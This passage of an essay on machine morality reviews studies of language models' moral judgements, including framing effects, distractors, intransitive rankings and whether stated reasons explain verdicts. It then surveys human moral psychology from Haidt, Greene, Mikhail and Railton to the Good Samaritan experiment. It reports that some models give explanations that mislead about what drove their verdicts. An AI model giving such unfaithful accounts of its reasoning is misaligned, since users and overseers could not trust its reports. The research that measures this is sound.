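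A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found that their judgements shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when a benefit was stated (8.3). Most models reacted most strongly to the stated benefit. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its judgements would shift as theirs did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the originals and an older open model, OpenHermes, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts tracked people's more closely for benefits and for suffering. Correlations based on 20 dilemmas are rough, but they suggest that a test with fixed scenarios can miss how a model's judgements change.

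Whether a model's answer takes a relationship into account can depend on which question it is asked. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone witnesses a crime and knows who did it. The crime ranges from minor to critical (for assault, from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones), and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered 1,296 prompts. A third asked whether it is right to report the crime, a third whether people do report it, and a third whether the model itself would.

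When the models were asked what is right, the median rate of reporting was above 90% for each of them. The rates they predicted for people were much lower and fell as the relationship grew closer. The models' own decisions stayed close to their judgements of what is right. For example, when a best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right, mostly citing fairness, but predicted that people wouldn't report him, citing loyalty.

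The models thus had some grasp of how people's behaviour can differ from their judgements, as the tired nurse's did. Someone who wants to predict what people will do should therefore ask a model what they would do, although this study doesn't show how accurate such predictions are. The study treats the models' own decisions as too rigid and socially insensitive. That criticism makes sense if a model is supposed to act as people do, but an adviser who recommends reporting a friend for a serious assault may be right. When asked "Do you report it in that situation?", the models also gave only another judgement, since they had no crime to report and nobody to protect.

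### Finding what matters in a story

In both studies, a short sentence states the relationship or suffering that is supposed to matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find such features themselves. In its first experiment, six models and a group of laypeople responded to 12 published dilemmas. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why each mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers. None of the models did worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

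Published dilemmas make the first task, identifying the morally relevant features, easy, however. Their writers leave out irrelevant details, use morally loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and usually end with a question that points to the conflict. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Claude had the lowest score, which implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the laypeople's about 41% of the time. All six models did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features and drawing a conclusion.

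The weaker models therefore had trouble noticing what mattered, before any reasoning began. The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each story but took each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. They did this in both experiments, though, so it can't explain why the models' lead disappeared. The change in stories and assessors might explain part of it. Professional philosophers in the second experiment scored no better than laypeople. Either their training didn't help with these stories or the lay assessors didn't reward it. If they didn't reward it, the scores are a doubtful measure of moral skill.

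Few researchers test whether language models can pick out the morally relevant details of a situation for themselves. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. It counts only one that gave models a raw stream of information to work from, while almost all the others supplied scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. Most of these tests therefore measure how models judge a description that somebody has prepared, much as an ethicist prepares duty scores for GenEth. Sixty-six papers used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

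### Context that ought not to matter

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways that preserved the underlying conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers also tested 100 unaltered posts, changing only how they asked for the verdict.

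| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The order (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| The instructions (removed altogether) | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the story changed the models' judgements no more than repeating the same question did. Retelling it from another point of view had a much larger effect, though these versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which may account for some of the change. Some persuasive remarks are also evidence. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator that a careful judge might well take into account.

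Remarks that contain no evidence can also change a model's judgement. One man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. His post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the ending was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence slightly increased blame for the narrator.

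Changes to the instructions are harder to excuse, because the story stays the same. The 55% figure is probably too high, since another model had to sort free-form advice into five verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain why the share of responses that blamed the narrator also fell from 38% to 9%. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

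Even with extended reasoning, four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the method of asking changed. Verdicts were stable in 38% of the cases where the models rechecked their reasoning under every method, compared with 76% of the cases where they did no rechecking. Hard cases probably cause both the rechecking and the instability.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed an idea from experiments on people and put a short episode before each dilemma. The episode was pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and the word "Later" introduced the dilemma. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three or four billion weights each.

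Even when a dilemma had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding an unpleasant episode to the prompt made Llama 3.2 about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right act than it was with no episode. Compared with a neutral episode, however, the largest drop for any model was about 9 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding a story to the prompt, whatever its mood.

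Mood had a larger effect when the models judged other people. On everyday situations from Delphi's training data, unpleasant episodes made Gemma 3 53 points more likely to answer "wrong" than neutral ones did. On long Reddit posts, the episodes still changed verdicts, but in no consistent direction. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made two of them worse.

Letting Qwen3 reason first didn't help much either, and its reasoning suggests why. When one episode mentioned an untidy roommate, Qwen3 wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. It treated a question about what to do as one about what someone in that position was likely to do. A model trained to continue text plausibly could easily make this mistake.

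The effects were smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the other models, so current frontier models may be harder to distract than a model with three billion weights. Shaw and colleagues also concede that people may disagree about which details are irrelevant. Still, these results complicate the objection that machine morality leaves out context-sensitive processes. Unlike a logic engine, a language model may respond to a mention of a foul smell even though no one intended it to, but its response need not come from the same kind of process as a person's.

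### A moral ranking made by averaging

If verdicts depend on wording and order, an average over many of them may describe a set of values that the model never applies. Wasson and colleagues tested this by asking five models which of two one-sentence moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and were divided into six groups of seven, from severe to mild. Each model judged all 21 pairs in every group in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model's first token, so they didn't need repeated answers.

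To pass the test of *transitivity*, a model that treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C must also treat A as worse than C. Otherwise, no ranking of the three can represent its choices. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable choice in every pair. The model followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also ran a test that allows a model to switch between several rankings, and 13 sets passed it.

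They then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. This gave four of the five models a complete ranking much like most people's, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

An invented example shows how averaging can create an order from choices that have none.

| Probability of choosing the first as worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
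|---|---|---|---|
| Harm over unfairness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Unfairness over disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Harm over disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, harm is worse than unfairness, unfairness is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than harm, so the choices form a cycle. The second set forms a cycle in the opposite direction. The average is a consistent ranking of harm, unfairness and disloyalty that describes neither set. Averaging here hides disagreement within one model, much as averaging voters' weights in the Moral Machine system hides disagreement between people.

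The individual choices were far from random, though. If a model had chosen at random in each of the 21 pairs, only about one set of choices in 400 would have fitted a ranking, whereas 36 of the 60 sets did. Different groups also contained different violations, so a sensible judge might rank them differently. The order of presentation is not a good reason to change a ranking, but swapping it changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. All five models ran without extended reasoning, because the method needs the probabilities of the first token, so the test can't show whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

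In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more structure in the moral judgements of ten models at or near the frontier in mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They asked the models which of two people was morally better, describing each person first by one act and then by two. From the 29,134 choices, they computed Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The sum of two acts' separate ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people who had done both.

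Much of the rest followed a pattern in which the models rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong higher than someone with two minor virtues, even when the acts added up to nearly the same total. All ten models showed this advantage, which averaged 35 Elo points, or a win in about 55% of direct comparisons.

Elo ratings place everyone on a single scale, so they can't reveal circular choices, and randomising the presentation order averages out the effect that Wasson and colleagues measured. But if the ratings of single acts were only an artefact of averaging, they probably wouldn't predict judgements of new combinations so well. The two results are compatible if a model has fairly stable tendencies that show up over many comparisons but don't reliably decide any particular close case, which matters to someone who asks about only one dilemma.

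### Whether stated reasons explain the verdict

People also give reasons after the fact for judgements they reached in other ways. With a language model, researchers can control whether the reasons come before or after the judgement. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine and asked them to give reasons either before or after choosing. Their method, MoralLens, uses another model to sort the reasons into 16 types, eight about consequences (such as saving the most lives) and eight about duties or fairness (such as protecting the vulnerable).

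Reasons about consequences made up about 53% of the reasons models gave before a choice and 62% of those they gave afterwards. Yet models favoured the larger group less when they chose first. On a scale from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group), they averaged 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues suspect that the choices made before reasoning came from learned associations with age or status, and that the models then put together a justification.

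The mismatch is suggestive but smaller than it looks, because reasons about consequences include years of life left and future contributions to society, and someone could honestly cite either for saving one child instead of five elderly people. Reasons given before a choice were also more closely related to the choices, but that comparison was between models. It shows that models which often mention the number of lives tend to save more of them, but not that the reasons in a given answer produced that answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results are another reason for caution, because asking for the explanation first changed about as many verdicts as moving the instructions.

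Shaw and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its verdict. On the Reddit posts, emotional episodes shifted the probability of some verdicts by as much as 28 points on average, yet the moral values the models mentioned in their reasoning hardly changed. Readers of those explanations could not have told that a foul smell had made a difference. However, the study recorded only which of five broad values appeared, so it could have missed subtler changes in the reasons.

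Explanations might still help people predict what a model will do next, even if they describe its workings badly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help other models predict their behaviour. But they helped least on Moral Machine dilemmas, where the standardised gain in prediction was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. About 7% of frontier models' explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports a related failure in some models, which justified their choices with reasoning typical of a more advanced stage of moral development than the choices themselves.

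*MoReBench* (2025) tries to measure whether models' reasons are good, which is a separate question from whether those reasons explain their verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of points that a good analysis should cover, written by experts in moral philosophy. An automated judge checks a model's answer against the list. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. That pattern would fit models that have learned to sound inoffensive without arguing well.

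In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute this pessimistic reading, although Lazar also worked on Kilov and colleagues' experiments and on the survey of 69 papers. They point out that the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and no essay mentions everything relevant. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote lists too, these covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with 68% to 72% for the essays. The models' lists also included many relevant points the philosophers had left out.

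Zhu and Lazar then found that some criteria were stricter than the benchmark's own guidelines allow, for example because they required two points at once or required a point to be expressed in a particular way. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to make them more general, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. No human has written essays for the same test, so nobody knows how the original scores compare with what a person would score.

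Their point about the missing human comparison is strong, but the higher scores are less impressive because models loosened the criteria, which made them easier to meet. The revised test also barely separates large models from small ones. Gemma 3, with four billion weights, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either even small models can analyse dilemmas well, or the revised criteria give more credit for mentioning a consideration than for arguing from it. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could do well on them and still miss what matters in a messier situation.

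They also leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Better criteria wouldn't answer that, because the automated judge assesses only the finished text. An essay can cover every consideration on a philosopher's list without having influenced the accompanying verdict.

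## How people reach moral judgements

People, too, give reasons that may have played no part in their moral judgements. The objection to machine morality rests partly on psychologists' evidence that people do this routinely. If people usually judge first and look for reasons afterwards, a system that derives its judgements from reasons is a poor model of how they judge, no matter how often it reaches the same judgements.

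For decades, most moral psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas and graded the reasons they gave. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg thought that conscious reasoning in words produces moral judgements. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that this reasoning usually comes after the judgement.

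### Haidt's six links

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of having weighed any evidence. Reasoning has steps, and the person is conscious of at least some of them. He counts both intuition and reasoning as cognition, so he isn't contrasting emotion with thought.

Haidt's social intuitionist model connects intuition, judgement and reasoning by six links. Suppose a nurse, Anna, sees a colleague hide a tablet in a patient's yoghurt.

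- **Intuitive judgement.** The act strikes Anna as wrong as soon as she sees it.
- **Post hoc reasoning.** She looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has, and finds the patient's lack of consent.
- **Reasoned persuasion.** She puts this argument to another nurse, Ben. If it works, it does so by giving him a new intuition (he pictures someone tricking him), not by its logic.
- **Social persuasion.** Ben may condemn the act just because Anna does and he likes her.
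- **Reasoned judgement.** Anna may argue herself out of her first reaction, perhaps because the patient can no longer make such decisions. Haidt expects this to be rare and to need a weak intuition and attention to spare.
- **Private reflection.** She imagines being the colleague, with a patient who will be ill by evening without the drug, and a second intuition competes with the first. The stronger may win, or she may apply a rule to choose between them.

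Haidt thinks the first four links in his model account for most moral judgement, so reasoning matters mainly when people use it to influence each other. He likens someone defending a judgement to a lawyer building a case. The claim is descriptive, and he accepts that following intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy. He also presents the model as a proposal, because much of his evidence comes from research on subjects other than morality.

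Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much an act would bother people predicted their condemnation of it better than their claims about harm did. The evidence that people reason like lawyers, defending a view they already hold, is less direct. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most demonstrations of biased reasoning concern people's views of themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, whereas moral judgements are often about strangers. But it also finds that moral convictions can bias later reasoning.

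### Judgements without reasons

Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately call this wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story rules these out, and often end by saying they can't explain why but know it's wrong. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

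The evidence came from *Moral dumbfounding*, a report by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), who interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer argued against whatever reasons the students gave, but the share who accepted what Julie and Mark did rose only from 20% to 32%. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of notes on this research, a second study gave half the participants a distracting task. They were dumbfounded more often but judged the acts just as before, as one would expect if finding reasons takes attention and judging doesn't.

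Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship averaged only 25, and the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences averaged 20.

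They then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. When the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But all 21 also said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to drop them or had thought they had to assume the act was harmless.

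In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object to the act. Of 53 students, only 14 both believed the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of these 14 said the act was fine. Of the four who condemned it, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53. One out of 14 is a fairer figure, since the other 39 had a reason to object and so couldn't have been dumbfounded, but 14 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

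A person's reason for a judgement may not have produced that judgement. Royzman and colleagues concede that people may infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they had already condemned them. Disbelief in the harmless ending predicted condemnation, and disgust added nothing significant once that disbelief was accounted for. But the students judged the act four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, so the study can't show which came first. It seriously weakens the claim that people have no reasons, but does less to weaken Haidt's claim that reasons come after the judgement.

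*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Royzman's criteria for dumbfounding had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with under 10% for criteria that some of the same researchers developed later. With the newer criteria, some people were still dumbfounded, though fewer than the original interviews suggested. McHugh and colleagues think people are dumbfounded because they learn to class taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing why. They add that people who deliberately apply a rule often enough can come to apply it automatically, so a judgement that is now instant may have started as reasoning.

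### Defending the opposite view

People can also give reasons for a judgement they never made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 volunteers in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles and the others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

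The questionnaire used a trick to reverse some of the statements after participants had rated them. The original statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over the reversed versions on the first page. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page. When they turned back, their ratings were next to the opposite statements, so someone who had firmly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to agree just as firmly with permitting it. The experimenter asked them to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain each one.

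Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals. Researchers have replicated this effect, known as *choice blindness*, in a variety of domains (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*).

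A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of how a person reached a view, as it is for a language model that explains its choice afterwards. But the experiment doesn't show that the original ratings lacked reasons, because someone who sees a good case on both sides of the surveillance question could sincerely argue either. Hall and colleagues also raise a fair objection to Haidt's side, that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements ought to have felt wrong. However, a sentence about surveillance policy may stir less feeling than the sight of a colleague hiding a tablet.

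### Values on actions and values on outcomes

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger everyday role than Haidt does. His dual-process theory starts from the standard forms of the switch and push trolley cases, known as Switch and Footbridge. In these versions, five workers are in danger instead of two, and the man to be pushed is on a footbridge. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man.

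As *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* explains, Greene attributes the two answers to different processes. A fast process that needs little attention produces characteristically deontological responses, such as "it's wrong despite the benefits", while a slower and more demanding one produces characteristically consequentialist responses, such as "better to save more lives". In Footbridge, the thought of killing someone with one's own hands triggers a strong, fast reaction. Switch triggers a much weaker one, which allows the slower process to base the judgement on the number of lives saved.

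If this is right, distracting people should slow down only their consequentialist answers, and Greene and colleagues found this in 2008. Time pressure should also make those answers less common. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that it did when killing one person would save only a few, but not when it would save very many. So either the fast process takes some account of numbers, or counting lives takes little effort when the difference is huge. Both possibilities make the distinction between Greene's two processes less sharp.

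Fiery Cushman draws the line differently, using an idea from research on how animals and machines learn from rewards. One way to choose is to attach a value to the action itself, based on how it has turned out before. After each attempt, a simple learning rule moves the value part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + *α* × (result − old value)

Here *α* sets how fast the learner adjusts. Suppose a child's value for pushing people starts at 0, *α* is 0.2, and every push ends in tears and a scolding, which counts as −1. The value is −0.2 after one push, −0.36 after two and about −0.49 after three. As an adult, that child will recoil from pushing someone no matter what the push would achieve, because the value contains no information about consequences.

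The other way is to predict where each action will lead and attach values to the outcomes. On the footbridge, that means comparing one death with five, which favours pushing. Cushman argues that moral dilemmas feel difficult because the value of the action conflicts with the value of the outcome. The conflict is weaker in Switch because few people have been scolded for pulling a lever, so the action itself has little negative value.

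Cushman's account supports the objection to machine morality more than Greene's does. Greene ties the fast process to emotion, but an emotional reaction could still depend on hidden rules that determine what triggers it. Cushman proposes a specific mechanism, looking up a stored value, which isn't symbolic inference and contains no rule about persons, consent or harm that could be deleted.

### Mikhail's unconscious grammar

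John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks that fast judgement does involve rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* groups him with Marc Hauser and Susan Dwyer, who compare morality to language as Noam Chomsky described it. On this view, people are born with the capacity for moral judgement and some limits on its content, and each culture develops its own morality within those limits. Mikhail argues that moral judgements are like judgements about grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "nurse the tablet took a" is wrong, though many couldn't state the rule it breaks.

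In his analysis, people who hear a trolley story unconsciously turn it into a structured plan. They put the events in order, connect causes with effects, mark the effects as good or bad, and work out which effects are the agent's goal, which are means to it and which are side effects. They then apply rules that resemble those of the law, including the doctrine of double effect and a prohibition on battery, which is harmful contact the victim hasn't agreed to.

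For the two trolley cases, the plans are:

**Switch:** throw the switch → the trolley turns → the five survive. *Side effect:* the trolley hits one man.

**Footbridge:** push the man → the trolley hits him and stops → the five survive.

In Switch, the rescue doesn't depend on hitting the man, since the five would still live if he stepped off the side track in time. Hitting him is a side effect, and five lives outweigh one, so the doctrine permits the act. In Footbridge, the push is itself a battery, and the five would die if the man rolled clear of the trolley. The harm to him is a means of saving them, so the prohibition applies however good the result.

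Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's double-effect program separated its own switch and push cases in the same way. If Mikhail is right, human intuition works rather like a logic engine whose steps people can't see. That would help explain why, as Allman and Woodward (2008) point out in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, almost nobody can justify their answers to the two cases.

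An experiment by Joshua Knobe poses a difficulty for Mikhail, whose rules use the agent's intention to reach a moral verdict. Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally, although his attitude to the environment was the same in both stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people sometimes judge an effect to be bad before they decide whether the agent intended it. An account in which people always judge intention first is therefore too simple.

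### Railton's learned intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton agrees that fast judgement is intelligent but doubts that it relies on built-in moral rules. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he argues that people learn to make such judgements in the same way they learn about physical objects and other minds, by predicting what will happen and correcting their mistakes. Neural networks have learned much of the structure of language from examples, without a programmed grammar, which weakens the case that children need an innate one. By the age of three or four, children will also resist an authority's instruction if they think it harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason, which suggests they do more than absorb the rules adults give them.

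Allman and Woodward give an example of how good such learning can be. A novice nurse thought a premature baby was stable, though she had noticed that the baby was lethargic and a little cooler than before. An experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny", saw that her skin was mottled and her belly rounded, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby had an early-stage infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse had learned from many earlier cases which combinations of signs mattered. She probably couldn't have stated a rule that reproduced her judgement, but her intuition was based on good reasons.

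Railton thinks moral intuitions also draw on a learned model, in this case of people and situations. When he asks his students at the University of Michigan about trolley cases, he adds three that are less familiar than Switch and Footbridge.

| Case | How the one man is hit | Means to the rescue? | Force used on him? | Students who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley is diverted onto his track | No | No | About 80% |
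| Footbridge | Someone pushes him into its path | Yes | Yes | About 25% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but his body stops the trolley | Yes | No | About 80% |
| Beckon | Someone beckons him onto the track, and his body stops the trolley | Yes | No | 30–40% |
| Wave | Someone waves the five off the track, and he steps onto it | No | No | 70–90% |

The Beckon case is a problem for the idea that people recoil from using force, because the agent only makes a gesture from a distance. It is also a problem for Cushman's account, unless the bad value belongs to something more abstract than a movement, such as luring a person into danger. The Loop case is a problem for Mikhail's account, because most students would still pull the switch even though the man's body is what saves the five.

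The students' answers about trust, by contrast, fit all five cases. Most said they would trust a roommate less for acting in Footbridge or Beckon, while in the other three cases the most common answer was that their trust wouldn't change. Railton infers that they were asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He also asked about self-driving cars, where there is no such person. Over several years, approval for programming a car to kill its occupant rather than five pedestrians rose from 35% to 65%, while answers to the original trolley cases hardly changed.

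Railton calls these classroom polls only suggestive. The answers about trust have a further weakness, because anyone who thinks an act is wrong will probably have less trust in the person who did it. The loss of trust may therefore follow from the verdict instead of explaining it. Railton needs evidence that people assess character before they judge the act.

Learning does not guarantee good judgement either. The nurse could improve because medical tests showed her when she was wrong. Moral learners get feedback mostly from other people, who may share their prejudices, and Railton accepts that infants come to favour people they see as part of their own group. Even mature intuitions can respond to irrelevant context. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first as saving 200 people, three-quarters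 preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said instead that 400 would die under it, about three-quarters preferred the gamble.

### Why speed does not rule out symbols

Haidt lists pattern matching as a feature of intuition and symbol manipulation as a feature of reasoning. If that division is right, evidence that people judge by intuition is also evidence that they don't judge by symbolic inference. The experiments on dumbfounding and choice blindness show that people often can't report how they reached a judgement, or misreport it. But these results don't test the division, because we would expect them whether people judged without rules or followed rules unconsciously.

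Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite Hauser and Mikhail alongside Haidt for the view that moral judgement is rapid, automatic and unconscious. They add that a central motivation for this view is people's inability to explain their moral convictions. The same evidence has therefore led some researchers to explain moral judgement by quick feelings and others by an unconscious grammar. Richter criticises Mikhail as well as the builders of moral machines, and that criticism needs support from something other than the speed of moral judgements or people's inability to explain them. A theorem prover can settle a trolley case in about a second, and it would still be doing symbolic inference if it never printed its proof.

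Symbolic inference requires rules and representations that a person can inspect, but that person need not be the one making the judgement. A programmer can read a logic engine's rules even though the patient whose refusal it evaluates can't. Nobody knows whether a brain holds moral rules that a scientist could read in the same way. Correct predictions alone don't show that it does, because a neural network trained on enough examples could reproduce Mikhail's verdicts without storing his rules.

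The trolley cases Switch and Beckon both involve a small movement of the hand and the death of one man to save five, yet most students approve of one and not the other. A mere aversion to certain movements couldn't explain this difference, so the students must have registered who did what to whom and how the death was connected to the rescue. Even fast, intuitive judgement therefore seems to depend on a structured representation of the act, which is half of what symbolic inference requires. Mikhail and Railton disagree about whether rules or a learned model then produce the verdict.

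That dispute affects whether and how a machine could have moral intuitions. Haidt also lists as a difference that reasoning could run on any rule-following organism or machine, whereas intuition depends on the brain and body that house it. If Mikhail is right, a programmer could write down the rules of intuition. On Railton's account, a machine might instead acquire something similar from long experience of dealing with people, as he hopes. The students in his lectures, however, were judging short descriptions of trolley cases, much as Delphi did, rather than acting in real situations.

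## How situations change what people do

The students who answered Railton's trolley cases were responding to hypothetical situations. Psychologists have also given people real chances to help a stranger, cheat or give money away, and recorded what they do. The best-known of these experiments seem to show that trivial features of a situation affect moral behaviour more than principles do. They are the main evidence that conduct depends on context-sensitive processes, but much of that evidence comes from small samples, and later work has not supported some of the most quoted results.

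### Hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged the parable of the Good Samaritan in an alley at Princeton. In the parable, a priest and a Levite (a temple official) pass by an injured man, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. Forty seminary students each prepared a short talk in one building and walked to another to record it. About half were to speak about the parable and the rest about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

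The counts below follow from the percentages and averages that Darley and Batson reported. Telling someone in the next building about the man also counted as help.

| | Students who helped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Told to go straight over | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Already late | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Talk on the parable | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 | 29% |

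The difference between the first and third rows is 53 percentage points, but it is based on 18 people. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 8 to 78 points, so hurry very probably reduced helping, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Students who were about to discuss the parable helped more often than the others, by 24 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about −6 to 49 points, so a sample of forty students was too small to distinguish no effect from a large one. The study therefore doesn't prove that thinking about goodness fails to make people better, although people often retell it that way.

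Darley and Batson give two explanations for the effect of hurry. Some students said afterwards that they hadn't seen the scene as one that called for a moral decision. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain what they did. A logic engine can represent a conflict between keeping an appointment and helping a stranger, but not a failure to notice that the stranger needs help, because that fact is already in its input.

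The students had also filled in questionnaires about their religious outlook, and none of the scores predicted who would stop. Among the 16 who helped, however, those with more orthodox beliefs were more likely to press on with a plan, such as taking the man for coffee, after he said he only needed to rest. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide instantly whether to stop, but have more time for their character to influence how they help.

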